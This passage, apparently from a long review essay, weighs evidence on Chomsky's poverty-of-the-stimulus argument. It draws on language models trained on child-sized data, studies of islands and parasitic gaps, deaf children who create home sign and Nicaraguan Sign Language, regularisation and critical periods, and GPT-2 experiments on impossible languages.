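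A further experiment tested whether networks learn structure dependence as a general principle. Chomsky thought the child's mind contains the instruction "Construct a structure-dependent rule, ignoring all structure-independent rules", which would apply to any language. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on one language, with or without sentences that decide between the agreement rules, and then on English text without such sentences. When the first language was also English, the deciding sentences raised the score on an English test from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. Even from English to English, the effect disappeared if the researchers gave the words different codes in the two stages, so the networks' learning was tied to particular words. Yamaguchi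 and colleagues make no claim about children, but the result shows that a network can follow a structural rule without anything like Chomsky's instruction.

### A child's share of words

In much of the recent work, researchers try to match the amount of language that children hear. Estimates of the number of words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a child 30,000 years to hear at ten million a year. In 2023, a group of researchers started the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words.

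Most BabyLM entries take tests that cover English grammar in general. Yang and colleagues built a test, POSH-BENCH, specifically for cases that linguists have used to argue that the stimulus is poor. It has 4,500 minimal pairs on four topics:

- Questions, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?"
- Islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot reach into, such as the clause after "a rumor that".
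- Binding, which determines whom a word like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it must be the girl.
- "Wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

They trained transformers, LSTMs and word-chain models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles, and the rest was simple written text. For each size up to 50 million, they also made a version of the text without any sentences that directly decide the question and binding cases. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right (chance is 50%). The 10-million-word models in the table were trained on the version without those sentences.

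| | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 10M | LSTM, 100M | Word chain, 10M | Word chain, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 57.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 58.3 | 63.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 73.1 | 49.8 | 75.9 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 92.1 | 65.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four topics after only 10 million words, with no direct evidence. They take this as a challenge to the claim that only innate syntax makes such generalisation possible. That seems fair for islands, but the evidence from questions doesn't support it. The transformers scored 55.7% on questions, which is above chance, but a word-chain model that looks at five words at a time scored 60.7%, and it cannot be using the structural rule. With ten times as much text, the transformers'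 score fell to 51.9%, no better than guessing. The word-chain model also matched the transformer on "wanna" at 10 million words. Kodner and colleagues warned in 2023 that models can exploit accidental regularities in tests of this kind, and comparing their scores with a simple model's is a good way to detect this.

Including deciding questions in the training text made almost no difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.0% with these questions at their natural rate and 55.7% without them. The kind of text mattered more. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on questions at every size, scoring about 59% to 61%, but much worse on "wanna", which hardly ever appears in Wikipedia.

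Language models can do well on the test. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger transformers in the study but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, got 78.7% on questions and 95.1% on islands. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, got over 90% in every category. So the difficulty is learning the rule from what a child hears.

Children need less language input than transformers. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's scores on binding rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six, while transformers reached 73.1% after 100 million words, more than a child has heard by that age. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only had to choose between two sentences. The trends for questions are still hard to reconcile, since children improved from 38% to 80% within a few years and the transformers got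 no better with more text.

Yang and colleagues also tried building in three biases that researchers have proposed for human learners. The first was early training on nested brackets, which might prepare a network for nested phrases. The second was a design that steers the network's attention towards words that are close in the grammatical tree. The third made the network favour recent words at first and relaxed this preference over time, based on the idea that young children's limited memory helps them learn. On general grammar tests, the tree-based design helped most. On POSH-BENCH, it helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where a combination of brackets and limited memory did better. No bias helped with everything, which does not support the idea that a network needs only a single preference for hierarchy to learn like a child. However, other ways of building in the same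 biases might work better.

### Islands and parasitic gaps

Islands offer a stronger case for innate knowledge than yes/no questions do. A child could, at least in principle, hear yes/no questions that show which rule is correct, but islands require the child to learn that certain sentences never occur. In "What did the girl see?", linguists say that "what" fills a gap after "see", where the object would normally be. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, with its gap after "trust". "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical because its gap is inside an island, the phrase that begins with "after".

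In a 2024 study, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested whether language models know where gaps can go. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. Suppose a model reads "I know that the guide showed to the visitors". The object of "showed" is missing, so "to" might have a surprisal of ten bits. If the sentence starts with "I know what" instead, the gap is expected, and the surprisal might fall to three bits. Inside an island, "what" should make little or no difference. The models showed this pattern for many kinds of island. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy argued that a learner without built-in knowledge of syntax can therefore acquire these constraints from text.

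Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied in the same year with sentences in which a gap inside an island is acceptable. "Who did he trust after seeing?" has two gaps, one after "trust" and one after "seeing". The second would be ungrammatical alone, but the first makes it acceptable, so linguists call it a parasitic gap. Similarly, "What did she cook soup and eat?" is bad, but "What did she cook and eat?" is fine because the gap occurs in both halves joined by "and". A learner that applies only the rule that gaps cannot occur in islands, or that each question word has one gap, will get these sentences wrong.

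Models trained on about as much language as a child hears did little better than chance on these cases. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) extended the test to eight models, and all but LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of pairs. The paper treats language models as stand-ins for a learner with no linguistic bias, and concludes that such a learner would not acquire the rules for question words from a realistic amount of speech. This conclusion depends on how well the models represent unbiased learners in general, since another unbiased learner might succeed where these models fail.

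Larger models do succeed with parasitic gaps. According to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's judgments of them were almost perfect in English and good in Norwegian. It also correctly rejected most sentences in which a pronoun fills the gap that the parasitic gap depends on. A network can therefore learn even this rare construction by predicting text, which counts against the claim that probabilistic models cannot represent such grammar. The result is weak evidence about how children learn the construction, because GPT-4 learned from vastly more language than any child hears.

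Islands are also less uniform than a simple innate ban would suggest. "I know what he hates art and loves" is bad, but "What did he go out and buy?" is fine, although both have a gap in only one of the two parts joined by "and". *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) treats islands as a matter of degree and finds that transformers learn this too, blocking the link between question word and gap more strongly in some sentences than in others. Islands also differ between languages. Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can learn from Norwegian text that Norwegian allows some gaps that English forbids. If the boundaries vary, children must learn at least some of them from what they hear.

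Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, go further and argue that innate grammar does not help children with islands, structure dependence or several other classic problems. An innate rule about noun phrases, for example, is useless until the child can tell which of the words they hear form a noun phrase. This is a real gap in the nativist account, but other accounts must still explain how children solve these problems. Yang and colleagues' transformers learned a good deal about islands from 10 to 100 million words, a child-sized amount. In a stricter 2025 test by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues, models trained on similar amounts had not learned two of the same types of island, so estimates of how much such models learn still depend on the test.

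### Are these models anything like infants?

The most thorough criticism of this research so far is *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which examines BabyLM and related studies. Bazin and colleagues observe that researchers do not agree on what a realistic sample of a child's input is. In the second year of BabyLM, only about 19% of the winning model's training text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. A third-year winner in the 10-million-word category used no speech to children.

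A word limit also understates how much training a model gets. Many models go through their text several times, some up to ten, so a model limited to 100 million words may process a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of BabyLM have defended repetition by arguing that people can remember past speech and learn from it again. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about memory, and that the organisers offer no evidence for it.

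Even with these advantages, the models fall short of people. The best BabyLM entry got 81% on a broad test of English grammar after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual adults. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed speech did no better on that test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They suggest that children and language models must learn differently, since a good model of a child should be affected by whether it learns from a child's input or an encyclopedia. This inference is less secure, because the test covers common constructions that a model could learn from almost any English text, and POSH-BENCH did find differences between the two kinds of text.

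Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor proved it by failing. Several designs, trained on text containing roughly as much language as a child hears, have not learned the rule for yes/no questions, which most children master before they are six. This is evidence for step 5 of the argument, because words alone do not seem to be enough for the general learners tried so far. It is much weaker evidence for step 6, since the networks might lack a general bias, or information that a transcript leaves out, such as meaning. Yedetore and Najoung Kim reported in 2024 that networks handled questions better when trained on meaning as well as form, though mostly on artificial data. Sight cannot be essential, because blind children learn language too.

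Kodner and colleagues argue that success would not refute the argument either. A small model that learned like a child would do so because of its biases, and they ask what those biases would be if not a form of universal grammar. But universal grammar is specific to language, so a bias that came from predicting sequences of any kind would not be a form of it. Researchers could therefore learn something from a successful small model by testing whether its biases also helped it with things other than language. The model would still have to account for children who end up with more structure than their input contains, as some deaf children do.

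## Deaf children who create a language

Unlike the children in the studies of question formation, some deaf children have no complete language around them, yet they develop signing with more structure than anyone has shown them. This is the strongest evidence for Chomsky's view that does not depend on how well language models perform. The poverty of the stimulus argument relies on estimates of what children hear, whereas a deaf child's input may come from one or two people whom researchers can film.

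### Home sign

Some deaf children cannot learn speech and have hearing parents who know no sign language. These children communicate by gesture, and each develops a system that linguists call home sign.

In 1998, the psychologists Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared eight home signers aged about four, half American and half Taiwanese. They filmed the children at home with their hearing mothers and classified each gesture by its role, such as the actor, the thing acted on or the action. The children in both countries tended to leave out the same roles and put the rest in a similar order, usually with the thing acted on before the action. For example, a child might point at a snack and then mime eating. The mothers' gestures did not follow the same patterns, so the children cannot simply have copied them.

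Later studies found other kinds of structure. In 2005, Marie Coppola and Elissa Newport reported that adult home signers in Nicaragua treat the subject of a sentence as a grammatical category, distinct from the one who performs the action. Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025), in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, compared how deaf children and their hearing mothers used two handshapes, a pointing finger and an open flat hand. They concluded that children can create the beginnings of a phonology without an example to learn from. A phonology is the stock of distinct forms from which a language builds its words or signs.

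Home sign is still much less than a full language. According to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, home signers do not consistently separate how something moves from where it goes. They also lack a community, because their hearing relatives use the gestures with them but not with each other.

### A new language in Managua

Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another before the 1970s and no shared sign language. That changed when an enlarged special school opened in Managua in 1977 and a vocational school in 1981. The teachers used Spanish, with little success, but the pupils began signing to each other. Their signing developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language as each new group of children learned from those already there.

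Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, compared three groups of ten signers, who had joined this community before 1984, between 1984 and 1993, or later. All thirty had started signing by the age of six. Each watched an animated cartoon and told its story to a peer. Ten hearing Nicaraguans told the story in Spanish, and the researchers analysed only the gestures they made while speaking.

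The researchers looked at descriptions of movement, such as rolling down a hill. A hand can show the manner (rolling) and the path (down) in a single movement, just as they occur together in the event. English, like most languages, puts them in separate words. The table shows how often each group combined manner and path in one movement and how often it put them in sequence. The rows can add up to more than 100% because one description could do both.

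| | Together | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort | 38% | 73% |

Splitting the event loses information, since "roll descend" could mean rolling first and descending afterwards. Signers in all three cohorts sometimes repeated a sign before and after another, as in "roll descend roll", to show that the two belong together. Such a unit can go inside a larger one, as in "waddle roll descend roll waddle", so the new language had the kind of nesting Chomsky considers central. The Spanish speakers' gestures contained no such constructions.

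The first cohort's signing was still closer to the gestures around them some twenty years after younger children had changed the language. Senghas and colleagues infer that children can take signs apart and recombine them in ways that adolescents and adults mostly cannot. The groups are small, but the jump from 27% to 78% is large, and other evidence is consistent with it. In *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024) found that second-cohort signers spread a meaning over several verbs more often than either home signers or the first cohort.

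### Making inconsistent input regular

Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied Simon, a deaf boy whose deaf parents both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15. They were his only source of the language, and they made many errors in the parts of signs that carry grammatical meaning. At seven, Simon took a test of these parts, as did his parents and eight children of native signers. He was much more consistent than his parents, and on most of them he did as well as the eight children.

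Simon seems to have picked whichever form his parents used most often in a given context and used it nearly all the time. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) studied this process under controlled conditions in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, teaching people a small artificial language over five days. One of two meaningless words, "ka" or "po", followed every noun. In one version, the more common word appeared 67% of the time, unpredictably. Adults used it 67% of the time, whereas five- and six-year-olds used it 86% of the time.

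In a second version, the proportions were the same but each noun always took the same word. The children used the more common word 67% of the time, like the adults, and mostly with the right nouns. So children can learn a rarer form, but they remove variation that follows no rule.

When the researchers changed the split to 60–40, the youngest children used the more common word 73% of the time. Children aged seven and eight used it 60% of the time, matching the input. The difference between the youngest children and adults was only marginally significant in this experiment, so the evidence that the tendency to overuse the more common word fades this early is weaker than the evidence that young children have it.

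### Critical periods

A critical period is a stage of life when learning something is easier than it will ever be again. The first Nicaraguan cohort is evidence that language has one, and so are children who learn their first language late. Berk (2003), in *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language*, followed two deaf children, Mei and Cal, who began learning ASL at about six. They made more errors than two deaf children of signing parents, mostly on verbs that change form to agree with their subject or object.

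Late learners' signing also resembles a young language. According to *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, deaf people who learned ASL late as a first language tend to mention only one person or animal per verb. The first three Nicaraguan cohorts did the same, expressing "the woman pushed the man" as something like "woman push, man fall".

The decline comes later for second languages. In 2018, Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues analysed grammar tests from about two thirds of a million English speakers and estimated that the ability to learn grammar starts to fall at about 17.

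Researchers disagree about whether brain maturation or experience causes the age effect. Thiessen, Girard and Erickson (2016), in *Statistical learning and the critical period*, argue that a single learning mechanism that works the same way throughout life could produce it, for example if habits from a first language get in the way of a second. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether experience alone is enough by training language models on pairs of languages and delaying the second. The delay did not make the second language harder to learn. A critical period is therefore not an inevitable result of statistical learning, which they say is consistent with an innate mechanism.

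Researchers can give a model a critical period by adding a training penalty that makes its weights harder to change. This resembles a maturing brain more than the effect of experience. *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes* (2025) explores a different idea, also tested by Yang and colleagues, that limited memory helps early in learning. Transformers with this early limit did better on grammar tests than those without it. This might explain why starting with limited memory helps, but not why the ability to learn declines later.

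### Where the extra structure comes from

Nativists think that part of our knowledge of language is innate and specific to language. They argue that structure missing from the input must come from the child. They also argue that languages around the world have this kind of structure, and that the ability to create it fades with age while general learning ability improves.

The child almost certainly contributes something, but the contribution might not be specific to language. One alternative explanation is the need to communicate. The mothers in Goldin-Meadow's studies and the Spanish speakers in Managua were talking while they gestured, so their gestures did not have to convey the whole message. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes an experiment in which hearing adults who knew no sign language described movements with gestures. When they also spoke, they tended to show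 the moving object and its path in one gesture, but when they had to stay silent, they used a separate gesture for each.

Adults can therefore start breaking events into parts as soon as they have to rely on their hands, so the contrast with speakers' gestures is weaker evidence for a special ability of children than it seems. But the need to communicate by hand does not explain the difference between the first and second cohorts, since both relied on signing. It also does not explain Simon's case, since his parents communicated well with him using inconsistent forms.

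A general learning mechanism might explain Simon's signing. In a 2014 paper, Mandelshtam and Komarova describe a learning algorithm, related to reinforcement learning, that makes the most common form in its input even more common in its output. It reproduces several features of Simon's signing without any built-in expectations about the patterns a language contains. Using each form in proportion to the square of its frequency also makes the most common form more common. A 70–30 split then becomes 49 to 9, or about 84–16.

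In 2019, Vanessa Ferdinand, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith tested whether regularising is specific to language. Adults regularised more when a task demanded more of their memory, whatever the material, and they also regularised linguistic material more than other material. The tendency therefore seems partly general and partly specific to language, although adults could have acquired the specific part through a lifetime of using words.

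Transmission from learner to learner can strengthen a weak bias. Suppose a form makes up 60% of the input and each generation follows the squaring rule above. The first generation uses it 69% of the time, the second 84% and the third 96%. No single learner changes the language much, but after three generations it is almost regular.

Linguists call this process iterated learning. In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked adults to learn made-up names for coloured moving shapes, and then to name all the shapes, including some they had not seen. Each person's answers became the next person's lesson. At first the languages lost words until a few names covered everything, which made them easy to learn but left many shapes with the same name. When the researchers removed duplicate names before each lesson, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, although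 no participant set out to design them that way.

Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, attributes Nicaraguan Sign Language to the improvisation of home sign, interaction among signers, and iterated learning across cohorts. His account fits the evidence well. Home signers, who only improvise, develop a consistent order of gestures, but signers regularly separated manner from path only once there was a community and a second cohort. Nativists can reply that Kirby's adult participants already spoke a language, and that home signers and Simon added structure without any chain of learners.

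Senghas and colleagues think that learning abilities and languages probably shaped each other, but they reject the idea that culture alone created the basic structure of language. The abilities they identify, breaking wholes into parts and putting the parts in sequence, could be useful for many things besides language.

Newport, whose experiments provide much of the evidence on regularisation, does not think it requires a strict innate grammar either. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *A promise of LLMs*, compare language learning to the way ducklings become attached to their mother. Ducklings prefer to follow some moving objects over others, follow more strongly if they have to work for it, and grow afraid of new things after a while. Together, these graded tendencies nearly always attach them to a duck, though nothing specifies that outcome in advance.

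### Do languages have anything in common?

If children bring the same universal grammar to every language, all languages should share some properties. Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009) that it is very hard to find even one structural property that all languages have. Some languages, for example, have no separate class of adjectives, and some allow the words of a phrase to be scattered across the sentence. Evans and Levinson attributed the features that many languages share to the demands of communication, the limits of human cognition and historical descent.

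The linguist Mark Baker replied that universals are abstract and do not show on the surface. His example was the principle that a verb combines with its object before its subject, whatever the word order. This is a reasonable defence, but the more abstract a universal is, the more the evidence for it depends on accepting a particular analysis of each language.

The best-known dispute is about Pirahã, the language of a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon. In 2005, the linguist Daniel Everett, who had lived among them for years, reported that they never put one clause inside another. He attributed this to a culture that confines talk to immediate experience. Andrew Nevins, David Pesetsky and Cilene Rodrigues replied in 2009 that Everett's own earlier descriptions contained embedded clauses, and that better-known languages have some of the same restrictions. In 2016, Everett, Futrell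 and others searched a collection of Pirahã speech and found no clear case of recursive embedding. They concluded that a finite-state grammar could plausibly describe the language, though other analyses were possible.

Chomsky and two colleagues had argued in 2005 that finding a language without embedding would not matter, because the language faculty is a toolkit and not every language uses every tool. On this view, what matters is what Pirahã children can learn, and nobody in the dispute claims that a Pirahã child who grew up with Portuguese would fail to learn its embedded clauses. Pirahã may therefore be a counterexample to the claim that every language has embedding, but not to the claim that every child is capable of it. But a general learning ability would also explain that capability, so the toolkit argument does not support innate grammar.

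Experiments on children are a better test of shared biases than surveys of languages. Jennifer Culbertson and Newport taught children artificial languages in which an adjective and a number came on opposite sides of the noun. The children tended to move them to the same side, which is the more common arrangement in the world's languages. This is evidence that learners share a preference, but not that they share a strict limit.

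### A test for language models

*Beyond the data gap* (McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, 2026) argues that comparisons between children and language models focus too much on how much data each needs. Children create structure that their input lacks, whereas models learn to reproduce the statistics of their training text. Children's first words are mostly names of concrete objects, and "the" and "of" come much later despite being far more frequent. A language model's early output is largely "the", full stops and commas. Models also produce correct syntax long before they make sense, while children convey meaning with single words before they combine them. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman conclude that children could still have innate mechanisms specific to language until models can account for these differences and for critical periods. This claim is more modest than Chomsky's, and the evidence supports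 it.

Regularisation is probably the easiest of these tests for a model to pass. A language model trained on Austin's unpredictable language should learn that the more common word has a probability of 67%. Its output then depends on how the software chooses words. If the software always picks the most probable word, which is a standard option, the model will use the more common word every time. In the version where each noun has its own word, the model will still use the rarer word where it belongs. This matches the children's pattern in both versions, but is more extreme. Wilcox and Newport say that large language models often don't regularise in this way, but whether they do depends partly on this setting.

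Introducing a distinction that its input lacks, as the Nicaraguan children did, would be harder for a model. In 2025, Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef had large language models learn artificial languages with no structure and use them to communicate with each other. The languages became somewhat structured, and passing them from one generation of models to the next made them easier to learn, as with Kirby's participants. But some vocabularies degenerated in ways that human ones do not. The models had also learned from huge amounts of human text beforehand, so their tendency toward structure may have come from people. A model that had never received language from anyone would be a closer parallel to a home signer.

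Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and children learn along different paths, but object to treating the limits of current models as permanent, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". They argue that language models still help to explain how language learning is possible, and that it would be informative to find a structure that no model could learn from as much data as a child gets. They agree that communication matters, and expect progress from training models to achieve goals and interact with one another.

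This is a fair answer to the objection about learning paths, but it does little to explain how a language could arise where there was none. To create a language, the models would have to end up with more structure than their training data contains, and there is no obvious reason why training them to predict the next word would lead to that.

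## Impossible languages

Home signers and the Nicaraguan children developed more structure than anyone had shown them. If universal grammar also restricts which languages children can acquire, as Chomsky argues, there must be some that no child could acquire, even from parents who spoke nothing else. Linguists call these impossible languages. In Chomsky's view, the possible ones are so alike that a Martian linguist might conclude that "there is a single human language, with differences only at the margins".

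The usual examples of impossible languages have rules that count words. No known language makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is, although the rule is simple to state and program. In 2023, Chomsky and his allies made such languages central to their case against language models.

### A learner without limits

In a 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Chomsky repeated his complaint that such models are too strong, saying that a large language model "does exactly as well with impossible systems as with languages". He wrote with Roberts and Watumull in the New York Times that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The linguist Andrea Moro and colleagues went further that year, writing that the distinction "cannot be formulated by definition" for a language model.

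The claim matters because a theory of human language should explain why languages are the way they are. If a learner could pick up the third-word rule for "not" as easily as the English rule, its success with English would not help explain why no language has the third-word rule. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject this conclusion, compare the view behind it to saying that someone who studies fish can learn nothing from submarine engineering.

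In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not learn language even in principle, because their representations lack structure. Chomsky's side now seems to have reversed the argument, objecting that networks can learn too much. According to the blog post *LLMs and Human Cognition*, both arguments assume that people learn by forming and testing explicit hypotheses, which can rule something out, whereas statistics can only make it unlikely. The post also points out a gap in the newer argument. A network might learn English very differently from a child but still process it similarly once trained. Its ability to learn other languages would then count against it as a model of acquisition, but not as a model of the adult speaker.

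### An impossible Italian

The best-known evidence that people treat impossible rules differently comes from a brain-imaging study that Mariacristina Musso, Moro and colleagues published in 2003. German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same words but depended on word positions. One invented rule put the Italian word for "not" after the third word of the sentence. In English, it would turn "Paolo eats the pear" into "Paolo eats the not pear".

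As the participants learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe important for language. It did not increase in the same way for the invented rules. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Moro, cite this study and a 2002 experiment with made-up languages as evidence that the human brain can tell the two kinds of rule apart and that language models cannot.

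The participants nevertheless learned the invented rules. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants reached similar accuracy on the impossible Italian and the real Italian, and improved at a similar rate on both. If learning impossible languages as well as real ones makes a language model uninformative about human language, it would make these adults uninformative too.

Chomsky's defenders reasonably answer that universal grammar concerns how children acquire a native language. An adult can learn the third-word rule by general reasoning, and the difference in Broca's area fits this account. However, the participants had also spent decades using a language whose rules refer to phrases, so the difference could come from experience instead of innate structure. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean raising children with only an impossible language. Bolhuis and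 colleagues state that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, but the support they cite is Chomsky's own 1971 lectures. The rarity of linear errors in children's questions is better evidence, though it shows only that children prefer the structural rule in a language that has it.

### GPT-2 and altered English

The 2023 Times essay linked to the one experiment on neural language models that Chomsky's side could then cite. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had shown in 2020 that recurrent networks could learn English with partly reversed sentences or a randomised vocabulary well enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. This supports the claim that networks can learn such languages, but it is weaker support for "equal facility", because accuracy on one task after training does not show how hard the language was to learn.

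Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, compared the learning process directly. They altered every sentence in the BabyLM text collection according to a rule, trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on the result, and repeated this for each rule. They tested each model on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way. The table shows how they altered "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

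| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
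| Even–odd | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker R reversed | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence reversed, including R | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Marker at the verb | S (singular) or P (plural) right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
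| Token counting | The marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word counting | The marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Kallini and colleagues compared the reversed languages with English that contained the marker R but no reversal, and compared the two counting languages with the one that has its marker at the verb. The comparison text contained the same markers, so the markers themselves could not account for any difference.

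Perplexities differed clearly after about 500 training steps. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by fixed shuffles and then local ones, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Shuffles within groups of three and the even–odd language came closest to English. The reversed languages were much closer to their comparison text than most shuffles were, and the counting languages were almost indistinguishable from theirs. English or its near equivalent always had the lowest perplexity. Kallini and colleagues also trained models without the component that gives GPT-2 each token's position, and the main results were the same.

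Part of this ranking does not depend on the learner. Nine different tokens can appear in 362,880 orders. If all of them are equally likely, even a perfect predictor's total surprisal for the sentence is up to about 18 bits higher than if only one order were possible. That is about two bits per token, enough to make perplexity roughly four times as high. Poor results on random shuffles are therefore no evidence about GPT-2's biases. Fixed shuffles are more informative because each shuffled sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence. A perfect predictor would assign both the same total surprisal, so the extra difficulty must come from how GPT-2 learns.

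The counting languages are the most relevant to the dispute, since they resemble the rules that Musso's participants learned. Perplexity barely differed among them, so Kallini and colleagues measured how strongly the models expected a marker in the correct place. GPT-2 learned to expect it in all three marker languages, most strongly when it came right after the verb. The model did better when the rule counted tokens, which are the basic units for GPT-2 but not for people, than when it counted words.

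They then examined how the models produced the right marker. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether its prediction changed from S to P. In all three languages, the information about grammatical number stayed at the subject for about the first three layers and then moved to the last token before the marker. In the language with the marker at the verb, this mechanism was almost perfect after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than in the counting languages.

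GPT-2 learned the natural rule faster, which contradicts "equal facility" for this model. But it also learned the impossible rules and handled them the same way as the natural one, unlike Musso's participants, whose brains responded differently to the two kinds of rule.

### More languages, less agreement

Kallini and colleagues used only English, and later studies tested whether their result holds for other languages. In 2025, Xiulin Yang, Tatsuya Aoyama, Yuekun Yao and Ethan Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models on 12 languages. The models mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of the same language. However, some real languages were harder to learn than some impossible versions of other languages.

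Tianyang Xu and colleagues studied languages that are implausible but not impossible. They altered English and Japanese to break word-order patterns that most languages follow. For example, languages that put the verb before its object, as in "eat the pear", usually also put words like "on" before the noun. An implausible English might keep "eat the pear" but change "on the table" to "the table on". Language models often learned the altered languages more slowly but reached similar perplexity. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that errors in altering the text could account for some or all of the difference.

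The strongest evidence for Chomsky's side comes from *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). They trained GPT-2 models on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They illustrate their six alterations to the languages mostly with Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Swapping the first and third words gives "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously", and swapping neighbours gives "Green colorless sleep ideas furiously". Full reversal gives "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", plus a marker. Without the marker, this is the string Chomsky used in 1957 as his ungrammatical example. The other alterations were a fixed shuffle, a partial reversal and a marker placed three tokens after each verb.

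The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons (nine languages with six alterations each), almost exactly what chance would produce (p = 0.892). In most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but full reversal and swapping the first and third words each made only two harder.

The swap moves only two words in each sentence, so any learner should find the altered text about as easy as the original. Excluding the swap raises the count to 26 of 45, which is still consistent with chance. Counting only the direction of each difference also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, but Ziv and colleagues report few large ones.

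Ziv and colleagues also compared all the real languages with all the altered ones. Perplexities varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language. Russian, Italian and their altered versions, for example, had higher perplexities than every altered version of the other languages. Ziv and colleagues see this as a failure to separate possible languages from impossible ones. But perplexity also depends on how many forms each word has and on what the texts are about, and a learner with strong human biases could show the same pattern, so the 54 comparisons within languages are better evidence.

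It isn't clear why Ziv and colleagues' results differ so much from those of Kallini and colleagues, since both groups trained small GPT-2 models and used similar alterations. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of using GPT-2's own tokens, as Kallini and colleagues did. They also changed the amount of training text and left out an initial phase in which the learning rate gradually rises. They acknowledge that these choices could have affected the results, but argue that a measure of what a model finds natural should not be so sensitive to them. This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about human language from either study.

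The design of the network matters too. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 models and LSTMs on reversed English and on English in which the position of a negative depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. Reversed English was the hardest for GPT-2, whose loss (the quantity that training reduces) was up to 2.25 times as high as on ordinary English. The odd–even rule was clearly harder than English on a small set of simple sentences, but barely harder on the BabyLM text. All the versions were about equally easy for the LSTMs, which fits what Mitchell and Bowers had found with recurrent networks. Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

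### Unnatural or merely complicated

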